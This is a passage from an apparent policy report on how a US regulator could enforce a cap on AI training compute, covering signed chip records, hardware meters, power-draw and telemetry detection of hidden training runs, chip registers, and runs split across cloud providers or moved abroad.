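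To enforce a cap, the chip or device would also have to sign a record at regular intervals, perhaps every hour. Each record would need the chip's identity, the time, the number of operations performed since the last record, and a hash of the program and weights in use. It should also include a hash of the previous record, so that removing one breaks the chain. In the example, each H100 does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. Over 1,250 hours, 5,000 chips would produce 6.25 million records totaling 9 × 10^24 operations. The real run would produce 9 million records totaling 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

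When a chip's records are missing, the safest rule is for the regulator to assume that the chip was working at its peak rate. At that rate, all 5,000 chips could perform 8.6 × 10^23 operations in 8-bit format in one unrecorded day, nearly the whole gap between the declared total and the cap. Chips fail often in large clusters, so the rule would need an exception for those that the owner can show were switched off.

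Signed logs would also let the regulator use spot checks to detect runs missing from the submitted record, by sampling chips instead of segments. Shavit proposed that chips regularly store a hash of their current weights, and that inspectors compare the logs of a random sample of chips with the declared runs. If a secret run uses 3,200 chips in a cluster of 100,000, the fraction f is 3.2%, and a sample of 100 chips has a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

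The system's reliability depends on who controls the keys. The chip's identity key should never leave the chip, and the regulator needs only the public keys. But the manufacturer could vouch for a false key, and anyone who extracted a real one could sign false records of what that chip was doing. Google trains its models on chips it designs itself, so it would be vouching for its own compute reports unless somebody else issued the keys.

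Attestation keys are also easier to extract than chip buyers might expect. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company recovered keys from Intel's protected environment by connecting less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory. They could then make unprotected Nvidia chips appear protected. Ansari notes that makers of these systems generally don't try to defend against sophisticated physical attacks, because they designed the systems to protect cloud customers from other customers and from the provider's software. Under a cap, the attacker would be the developer, who may own the machine and so have physical access to it.

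### Confidential computing

These signed reports come from the chips' confidential computing mode, which hides a customer's code and data even from the data centre's operator.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes how a developer could use chips' confidential mode to show a regulator that it had followed the rules. The chips would produce hashes of the code, data and weights they used. The developer would later reveal the originals inside a neutral data centre that neither side could spy on. Software there would check that the originals matched the hashes, test them against the rules, and tell the regulator only whether they complied.

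Confidential mode can now run across several AI chips at once, though some surveys of the field predate this. In April 2026, Ansari still described it as limited to one chip at a time, which would make it almost useless for a large training run. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, June 2026) tested it on eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in one server, with encrypted links between them, and found that training was 10% to 13% slower than in normal mode. A similar slowdown would add about $1.5 million to the $12.5 million rental for the declared run in the example.

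Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential computing. They assumed it is secure and did not measure traffic between servers, which makes up much of the work in a run on thousands of chips. They also found that confidential mode switches off the standard tools for tracing a chip's activity, because the traces could leak a customer's secrets. To get a count of operations, an inspector would need the manufacturer to add a signed total that reveals nothing else.

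### Adding a meter to the chip

Nobody sells an AI chip with a tamper-resistant count of its operations, and Ansari found no working prototype of one. He describes three designs:

- Manufacturers could adapt the counters that chips already have. This is the cheapest option and the easiest to cheat.
- They could spread thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each of which stops working when an allowance of computation runs out. One design uses 10,000 blocks that together would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but each would be physically exposed.
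- They could put a separate security processor next to the chip, inside a sealed enclosure. This concentrates the protection in one place but creates a single point of failure.

The third design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The security processor would monitor the instructions and data going in and out of the AI chip. It would issue signed "receipts" recording what data the chip processed and how, so a regulator could trace how a finished model was produced. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could permanently disable the chip. The regulator could change the rules by updating the software.

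A sealed box might also fit around existing servers. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then retrofit it to chips already in use. The example cluster has 625 servers of eight chips each, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s has 12,500. Inspectors would have to check each device for tampering before technicians installed it, and every server would have to be taken out of service for the installation. According to Ansari, nobody has published an estimate of how much the device would slow the chips.

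Harack and colleagues prefer devices that sit further away, such as on the network connections between servers. These devices would record a hash of all the data passing through and wouldn't need the most advanced manufacturing. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install them after as little as several months of focused work, but acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of doing this on a large scale are unknown.

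Building the functions into new chips would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, most clusters would have them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, a developer could train on older chips, so a law that relied on built-in meters would also have to restrict the use of chips without them.

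### Accounting for the whole cluster

Confirming one run leaves open what the developer's other chips were doing, or what the same chips did before and after it. Compute accounting compares the work that the owner declares with the time its chips had available. For each declared workload,

expected chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak rate per chip × utilisation × 3,600)

The inspector subtracts the expected hours for all workloads, including those that serve customers, from the hours available. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper, proposes that trusted machines re-run samples of the declared work while power meters or other sensors confirm the total.

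The method works only if the unexplained remainder is too small for an illegal run. A run of 10^25 operations would need about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or 1.4 million at the 8-bit peak. The table shows these amounts as shares of a year's capacity.

| H100s | Chip-hours in a year | Remainder that could hide 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation | The same at the 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
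| 5,000 | 44 million | 16% | 3.2% |
| 20,000 | 175 million | 4% | 0.8% |
| 100,000 | 876 million | 0.8% | 0.16% |

No training run reaches the peak, so a regulator could set the limit between the values in the last two columns. The largest owners would still have to explain more than 99% of their chips' time. Like the cluster register, the limit has to apply to an owner's total across all its clusters.

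The limit is even tighter for a developer that already has a legal model near the cap. If the example model's declared total of 9 × 10^24 operations were true, the developer could copy the model and secretly train the copy for another 10^24 operations, which would take only a tenth of the hours in the table. With 20,000 H100s, an unexplained remainder of 0.4% would be enough for this extra training.

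Errors in the expected hours could easily be larger than that. An owner that claims its customer-serving software is 5% slower than it is would free up 8.8 million H100-hours a year on a 20,000-chip cluster, more than enough to break the cap. Baker and colleagues list working out how fast a given workload should run as an open research question. Recalculation makes this harder, because an owner could claim to have repeated more work than it did.

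A regulator could reduce the error by making some of the chips unsuitable for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. Such a group can still run models for customers, because little data has to leave it. A group of 128 H100s running for a year provides about 1.1 million chip-hours, which is less than 10^25 operations even at peak 8-bit speed. The regulator could then leave these groups out of the accounts and focus on the remaining chips.

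Scher and Thiergart think bandwidth limits could be put in place in less than a year with existing technology, using network equipment, inspections and security cameras. The limits might interfere with services that generate images or video, which move more data. Training methods that need less communication are also improving. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. The limits would therefore have to be very low, and the regulator would need to review them regularly.

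### What is easier inside one country

Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. They were considering rivals such as the United States and China, which would have to agree on the design of every device and trusted machine. Scher and Thiergart, also writing mainly about treaties, point out that more access can make up for less advanced technology. An inspector who can read the code on a cluster doesn't need a device that proves what the code does while keeping it secret.

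A national regulator can get that access with a subpoena or a warrant, and it can choose the trusted machines itself. The US Department of Energy's laboratories, for example, already run large computers for classified work. Thirty re-runs of the example's segments would occupy 500 H100s for about 16 days. Developers would still worry about leaks, but federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year.

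A company evading a national cap is also a weaker opponent than a government evading a treaty. Ansari expects companies that cheat mainly to alter firmware, disguise workloads or exploit software flaws, and existing security features can address much of this. A government could use specialised laboratories to open and modify chips, or insert a flaw during manufacture.

Baker and colleagues note that parties to a treaty can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. But American prosecutors can't ask a jury to convict a developer of breaking a cap merely because its logs are missing, so Congress would have to make it a separate offence to train above a reporting threshold without keeping checkpoints and submitting their hashes.

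Published judgements of readiness vary, partly because the authors had different opponents in mind. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated each method's feasibility and estimated its development time. Ansari placed his 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed logs of chip use | High feasibility, under 1 year | Cloud billing and activity records deployable now |
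| On-site inspection | Possible immediately | Deployable now |
| Compute accounting | Medium, under 1 year | Not rated separately |
| Re-running segments | Medium, 1–5 years | Needs research and development |
| Attestation using confidential computing | Medium, 1–4 years | Near-term with commercial hardware, needs research against determined attackers |
| FlexHEG | Medium, 2–5 years | Needs research and development |
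| Operation counter built into the chip | Not rated separately | Needs research and development |

The estimate for re-running is probably too pessimistic for a domestic cap. Much of the difficulty that Scher and Thiergart describe comes from building a data centre that rival governments trust, which an American regulator wouldn't need. The regulator would still have to decide how closely a re-run must match the original, and it could do that by having each developer repeat some segments in front of inspectors before the main run starts.

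Ansari warns that nobody can enforce laws that depend on unfinished technology. A cap could require hashed checkpoints, a declared random seed and preserved activity logs from its first day, since these need only ordinary software and storage. It could add signed operation counts once chips or attached devices can produce them.

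## Finding training runs that were never declared

A regulator can test a declared run by re-running segments of it and reading signed chip records, but it has nothing to test when a run is undeclared. The run might be in a data centre the regulator knows about, on chips whose owner has declared other work for them. It might also use chips that are missing from the register, or chips split among enough owners and cloud providers that no single record looks large. In a known data centre, the regulator can measure what the machines are doing. It has to find unregistered chips first, through records of who bought, rented and powered them.

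### Detecting training from a site's power draw

Compute accounting can reveal chip-hours that an owner's declared workloads don't explain, but at the largest sites it has to be accurate to within 1%, and the owner supplies many of the figures. A power meter on the site's incoming cable gives the regulator evidence that doesn't come from the owner.

Training produces a regular pattern in a site's power draw because the chips work in step. In each training step, thousands of chips calculate at close to full power, then draw roughly 30% less while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls steadily. A site that answers customers' questions has no such steady rhythm, because its software continually adds new questions to the work in progress and removes finished ones.

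In October 2026, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, described software that finds this rhythm in four steps:

1. It cuts five minutes of meter readings into overlapping 16-second frames.
2. For each frame, it measures how strongly the power swings at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
3. It looks for the path from frame to frame that stays on the strongest swings, and deducts points whenever the path jumps to a different frequency.
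4. It reports training if the path's average score is above a threshold that only 1% of honest five-minute periods exceed.

The path-following method can follow a training run's rhythm as it drifts, which happens when a chip overheats or the network gets congested. Sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use the same technique to track faint, wandering signals. In simulations, a simpler test for one fixed frequency caught 98% of steady runs but only 23% of runs whose rhythm drifted moderately. The path-following method caught at least 96% at every level of drift, with a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period.

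The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Utility billing meters typically record only about every 15 minutes, so the regulator would have to install its own.

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated an operator who knows how the detector works and alters the training run to evade it. They tried eight strategies at 46 settings, and at 43 of those settings the detector still caught at least 95% of five-minute periods. The strongest strategy hid training in up to 73% of periods. But a real run lasts for weeks, and even a weak signal accumulates over time. After a day, the detector had caught 87% of runs that used this strategy, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Within six hours, it had caught every run that used the next strongest strategy.

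These strategies also made training less efficient. When Kimpson and colleagues tested them on a small language model, the one that hid best needed 93% more compute to reach the same prediction error, and the other needed 267% more. If the 93% penalty held for large models, a hidden run of 1.9 × 10^25 operations would produce a model no better than a legal run of 10^25, so nobody would gain by hiding a smaller run. A hidden run that matched an ordinary run of 5 × 10^25 operations would need nearly 10^26, and renting the chips would cost about $135 million instead of $70 million. But the test model had only 30 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the models a cap concerns, and the penalty might shrink with size.

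In April 2026, Ansari pointed out that no published study had measured how often power-based detection raises false alarms. The October paper gives false-alarm rates, but they come from simulated data. Its model of training power is based on published measurements of real hardware, but the researchers built the model of customer-serving power themselves and have not checked it against a real site. This makes the false-alarm rates less reliable, because they depend on how honest sites use power. An agency would need power recordings from real data centres before relying on the method. Owners treat these recordings as confidential, so Congress would probably have to require owners to share them.

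The detector also responds to any power load that has a rhythm like that of training. Running a finished model on a large batch of documents can produce one, as can some scientific computing and the chips' own power controllers. The site's job schedule would usually explain these alarms. Some data centres install equipment that smooths their power demand to protect the electricity grid, and this would weaken the signal. A second meter between that equipment and the chips would recover it.

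Very large sites need more meters. The simulated run used between 20% and 90% of the site's AI power, but a three-month run of 10^25 operations would occupy only about 3% of a cluster of 100,000 H100s. If the regulator metered each hall of 10,000 chips separately, the same run would account for about a third of one hall's load.

### What the false-alarm rate means for an agency

A 1% false-alarm rate would produce many alarms because it applies to every five-minute period at every site. An agency watching 300 sites, each with 288 periods a day, would get about 860 false alarms a day, or 315,000 a year. If each took an hour to check, the agency would need more than 100 full-time staff to check them.

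The day-long test is much more practical because it combines the periods before raising an alarm. It compares each period's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated honest periods and converts the result into a factor:

factor = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

Here p is roughly the share of honest periods that scored at least as high as the period being tested. A typical honest period has a p of about 0.5 and a factor of 0.7. A period that scores higher than all 5,000 honest periods has a factor of about 35. The test multiplies the factors together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000, so an undisguised run can trigger it after two periods, or ten minutes.

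At an honest site the product keeps shrinking, typically to about 10^-24 after one day. If an undeclared run began after weeks of honest work, the product would have to grow back from a tiny value before it could trigger an alarm, so the agency would have to restart the test regularly. With a daily restart and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, 300 sites would produce about 110 false alarms a year. Simulations gave a slightly higher rate, three alarms in 2,000 honest days, which is consistent with about 55 to 480 false alarms a year across the 300 sites.

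An agency could investigate two or three alarms a week, starting with sites that trigger the detector several days in a row, since an illegal run would last for weeks. If false alarms were independent, the same honest site would have them on two consecutive days only about once a decade among all 300 sites, but they probably wouldn't be independent. For example, a company that processes documents in bulk every night would trigger the detector every night, so the agency would need to find the cause once and keep a record of it.

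An alarm that correctly detects training would not prove a violation, because the cap allows runs below 10^25 operations and the leading laboratories train models all the time. An alarm is most informative at a site whose owner says it only runs models for customers. At other sites, the agency has to compare the alarm's dates with the declared runs. The meter can't measure the size of a run, so the agency should respond to a suspicious alarm by demanding the cluster's job records.

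### Reading the chips' own counters

The chips' built-in counters offer a closer view than a meter on the building. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, a June 2026 conference paper, Rahman and Tajdari examined whether ordinary readings from Nvidia chips could reveal training. They used nine readings, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, which the chips already provide once a second without slowing down. None of the readings reveals the customer's code or data.

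Researchers recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine kinds of chip, from a laptop's graphics processor to the B200. The workloads included training, serving finished models, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. The researchers then trained a classifier made of 400 decision trees, each of which votes on whether a 30-second sample comes from training. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It missed about 1% of training samples and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other samples as training.

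Training has a physical signature that is hard to remove. Because of the backward pass, training on a passage of text takes about three times as many operations as reading it, and the extra operations use energy. Rahman and Tajdari tested how well a determined customer could disguise this. In each of five rounds, they designed new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. The final classifier was right 95% of the time on average against kinds of disguise it had not been trained on. It was right at least 99.6% of the time when several chips trained together. It did worst against disguises designed by someone who had inspected its inner workings, detecting only 43% to 87% of them. Once it had been trained on examples of these too, it detected all of them.

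An agency should therefore keep its own version of the classifier secret, retrain it often, and test it on much larger jobs. The experiments used at most eight chips at a time and about 117 chip-hours in total, while a run of 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours. They covered only Nvidia chips, so they provide no evidence of how well the classifier works on the chips that Google designs for itself.

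The results also depend on nobody tampering with the readings. A cloud provider can read the counters on the chips it rents out, and its customers can't change them, but an owner who trains on its own chips could alter the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say the method would in that case need protected counters, signed readings and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. For the next few years, chip counters are therefore better suited to monitoring cloud customers, and outside power meters to monitoring companies with their own data centres.

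### Chips that are missing from the register

A training run of 10^25 operations needs little equipment. A cluster of 3,200 H100s could finish it in three months. Such a cluster would fill about 100 server racks and draw roughly 4.5 megawatts, about as much as a large hospital. With 800 chips, the run would take a year and draw about 1.1 megawatts. Most methods of finding data centres from outside work best on clusters of around 100,000 H100s, which draw about 140 megawatts.

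Satellite images can show a new building the size of several warehouses, its cooling plant and its substation. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that frontier-scale data centres are too large to hide from satellites and grid monitoring. But a hundred racks would fit in a few rooms of an existing building, so a satellite image would rarely be the first clue. It might help to confirm a tip, for example by showing new cooling units on the roof.

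Electricity companies know about new connections, but a demand of a few megawatts is ordinary. A 2025 Texas law that gives regulators more control over large new loads applies only to those of 75 megawatts or more. Ansari cites the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion weights, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts. Meter readings would show that a site's demand hardly falls at night or at weekends, which is unusual for an office but normal for a cold store or any data centre. A regulator could use a list of such sites only alongside a record of which ones had bought AI chips.

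Tracking chip sales is a more promising place to start than looking for secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart recommend it because few companies make and sell the chips, and because several modest sites may be able to work together on one training run. A regulator that knew where all the chips had gone would not need to identify data centres from the air.

Sales records are scattered. According to Avellar and Grunewald, some customers buy directly from Nvidia and others from server makers such as Dell, Lenovo and Super Micro. The rest buy through a few large distributors, which mostly sell to many small resellers. The government receives details of exports, including quantities and end users, but these filings only add up past shipments and don't show what a site holds today. A sale from one American company to another produces no export filing.

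A domestic register would therefore need reports from both sellers and buyers. The seller would report the serial numbers, the buyer and the delivery address, and the buyer would register the chips once its total holdings passed the threshold. Both parties would also have to report resales and scrapped chips. If a distributor reported delivering 600 H100s to a company that had registered none, the mismatch would be visible within weeks. Rahman notes that Meta had 419 hardware failures during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. Many of those chips were probably repaired and returned to use, but the register would need a record of the rest to distinguish scrapped chips from missing ones.

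The chip register would have to be very nearly complete. Suppose sellers had delivered the equivalent of 3 million H100s in the United States and the register accounted for 99% of them. The remaining 30,000 could carry out nine simultaneous training runs of 10^25 operations each in three months. Chips sold before the law took effect are the hardest to trace, and the regulator would have to reconstruct those sales from old invoices.

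Chips could also help prove where they are. In delay-based location verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within five milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the area. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high and think exporters could use it within about a year. It gives little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse, and it relies on nobody having extracted the chip's signing key. If many chips registered to one company stopped responding, the regulator would know where to send inspectors.

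Inspectors can check a sample of serial numbers against the register, but they need to do more than read labels. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with smuggling servers to China, and alleged that they had staged equipment to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that the machines work and verifying the identity of the people who show inspectors around. They also suggest that the authorities ask owners, at short notice, to send back a few randomly chosen chips, which an owner that no longer had them could not do.

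### Runs divided among several providers

A register of owners doesn't cover rented chips, and a provider's records cover only its own customers. These gaps allow compute structuring, in which a developer splits a run to stay below a reporting threshold. Heim and colleagues consider this fairly easy to detect within one provider, even if the run uses several of its data centres, but difficult to detect across providers.

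The term "structuring" comes from banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, and since 1986 it has been a crime to split up a transaction to avoid the report. Someone who deposits $9,000 on each of three days for that reason can go to prison for up to five years, even if they earned the money honestly. Banks must also add up a customer's cash transactions on the same day, and the Treasury keeps the reports from all banks in one database.

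Seferis and Fist (2026) draw the same parallel in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. A cap could borrow the low reporting threshold, the shared database and the separate offence of splitting. The Sanders-Casar bill already contains a version of that offence, since its penalties would apply to anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the pause, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*.

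Banking law also shows why the wording of the offence matters. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had split up payments to a casino, because prosecutors had not proved that he knew splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within the year. A law capping training compute could prevent this problem by requiring proof only that the developer meant to avoid a report or the limit.

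The parallel with banking is weaker on evidence, because a dollar is the same in every bank but chip-hours can be converted into operations only roughly. Developers also have ordinary reasons to use several providers, such as a chip shortage or a better price. The example below shows what the regulator would see if a developer rented from three providers over the same six months.

| Provider | H100-hours | Operations at 40% utilisation | What the provider's records show on their own |
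|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 million | 3.7 × 10^24 | A large customer below the cap |
| B | 2.4 million | 3.5 × 10^24 | A large customer below the cap |
| C | 2.5 million | 3.6 × 10^24 | A large customer below the cap |
| Together | 7.5 million | 1.1 × 10^25 | |

Each provider would report this customer, because the customer's usage at each one is well above the trigger of 700,000 H100-hours. Only the combined total is above the cap. The developer may have trained three separate models, so the total alone would not show a violation. The regulator would compare the total with the notices the developer had filed and demand the job records for any hours the notices did not explain.

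Provider records could also help show whether the jobs were part of the same training run. If one rental began as another ended, and data the size of a saved model moved from the first to the second, the two jobs were probably stages of one run. Regular traffic between two clusters running at the same time would suggest that they were training one model.

To find undeclared runs, the regulator should rely mainly on usage totals, which don't depend on how the parts of a run communicate. Network traffic is less dependable. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a review of governance problems, warns that newer training methods exchange data less often, which makes structuring (splitting a run to avoid reporting) significantly more feasible. It adds that monitoring traffic volumes and internet addresses will be difficult unless providers share information.

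Seferis and Fist reach their optimistic conclusion by assuming that:

- fewer than ten providers can support frontier training;
- each provider records the main facts about a job;
- each provider knows who its customers are;
- providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body;
- a developer wants to finish its model within about 18 months.

The assumption that there are few providers is doubtful for a run of 10^25 operations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that most of the data centres outside China that could train large models belonged to a few companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But a provider needs only a few hundred H100s to supply a tenth of such a run in three months, and many smaller companies rent out that number. A reporting trigger at a tenth of the cap would still force a developer to split the run among more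 than ten providers to avoid every report, as Heim and colleagues suggest. This only helps if small providers also have to report.

The database should keep a rolling 18-month total, because calendar-year totals would split a run that began in September and ended in April.

The totals are accurate only if customers are identified correctly. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) would make each provider responsible for detecting when one organisation is behind several accounts, which many already do to enforce their terms of service. It also suggests that a government team do its own spot checks on companies seeking large amounts of compute. To protect customers, providers could send the database coded identifiers instead of names, as long as they all used the same code for the same customer. The regulator would learn a customer's name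 only when the combined total passed the trigger.

Companies that train partly on their own chips and partly on rented ones would still escape detection if the regulator checked each record separately. The regulator could catch them by adding each company's registered capacity to the hours it has rented. Even rough figures would be enough to show that a company had several times the compute its declared runs required.

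### Foreign customers and training abroad

Owners and chips can be in different countries. Carnegie Endowment researchers explained in May 2026 that customers can rent computing power over the internet from anywhere. The November export rule restricts this only for companies from certain countries, so a French or Brazilian company can still rent chips in Virginia.

Under a domestic cap, a foreign customer renting chips in the United States would be easy to notice, because the provider's usage totals would include its use like any American customer's. Finding out who controls the customer would take longer, because the account may belong to a local subsidiary that knows little about its parent's plans. Prosecution might be impossible if the people responsible never came to the United States, but the provider could still stop the run by suspending the account.

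An American company's training run abroad is harder to notice, because it appears in no American provider's totals and its chips are on no American register. Congress would have to write the cap to cover such runs explicitly, because American courts otherwise presume that a federal law applies only within the United States, a rule the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). A law that covered foreign companies under American control would also close the gap that the BIS proposal leaves for subsidiaries.

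An American company that trained a model abroad would still leave records at home. If it owned the foreign data centre, the chips would appear in American export filings unless they had reached the site through foreign resellers. American companies must also give the tax authorities details of the foreign companies they control, including accounts that would show spending on servers or computing services. If the company rented chips, the provider would hold the evidence. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over customer records they control, even those stored abroad, so a warrant could reach the records of a run in Amazon's Irish data centres. A foreign provider would have no such duty unless Congress made reporting a condition of buying American chips.

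Most of these records arrive late. Tax returns follow the financial year, and an export filing shows only that chips have left. An employee's report might come sooner, so rewards for whistleblowers should also cover staff of foreign subsidiaries. The company would probably want to use the model in the United States, and the regulator could require anyone who offers a new model there to prove where and how they trained it. That would make the model less valuable, though it would not prevent the training.

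A domestic enforcer depends on other governments to find undeclared training runs abroad. The export controls that the bill's sponsors favour would not give an American inspector the right to enter a foreign data centre.

### Training spread over distant sites

Some developers have trained models over ordinary internet connections, often openly and with volunteers or partners in several countries. According to Rahman, the largest published run of this kind with infrequent data exchange took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the proposed cap. He calculates that developers could pass 10^25 this way, at a much higher cost than in a single data centre. His calculation extrapolates far beyond published experiments.

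A register that lists sites could miss a training run distributed across several of them, because each site might be too small to include. Listing owners instead, and adding up all the chips each one has, would reduce this problem. Distributed training also wastes some compute, so it needs more chips than a normal run, which makes chips missing from the register easier to notice in the sales records.

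Rahman rates chip registries, whistleblower programmes, inspections and ordinary intelligence work as the most effective responses, and limits on internet speed or monitoring of internet traffic as largely ineffective. He also recommends that the register's threshold take account of the chips' memory as well as their speed, because the memory at a site limits the size of model it can train. Each additional site would need a lease, an electricity account, deliveries and maintenance staff, all of which create records and potential witnesses. A longer run would give these more time to come to light.

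A cap would need a rule about who is responsible when many organisations contribute chips to one model. The natural choice is whoever coordinates the training, since they know the total compute. The coordinator should have to file one notice for the whole run, and the contributors should have to check that it was filed.

### Six cases

The table applies these channels to six kinds of breach. Fine-tuning is the hardest to notice. If the law counts inherited compute, even a job as small as the hospital's could be illegal, and it would not stand out on any meter or invoice. The best evidence would be the model itself, since people who publish fine-tuned models usually name the original on the download page.

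| Case | What the routine reports would miss | Channel most likely to notice | How well it would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory secretly trains a model in its own data centre | The register lists the chips, but no report mentions the run | An outside power meter, followed by a demand for the cluster's job records | Well where the owner declares only customer services, less well where it also trains legally |
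| A laboratory rents from three clouds | Each provider's total is below the cap | Pooled provider totals | Well, if the providers use the same customer identifier |
| Someone fine-tunes an open model that is above the cap | The job is far below every reporting trigger | The published model's description, or a tip | Poorly, especially if the model stays private |
| A foreign-owned customer rents chips in the United States | The account may show only a local subsidiary | The provider's usage totals, followed by an ownership check | Well for stopping the run, poorly for prosecuting its owners |
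| A domestic company trains abroad | No American register or provider total includes the run | Export filings and company accounts, or a foreign provider's reports if Congress requires them | Usually too late to stop the run |
| A developer declares a run but understates its size | The declared total is below the cap | Invoices or electricity readings, followed by re-running sampled segments | Best of the six, because the regulator knows where to look |
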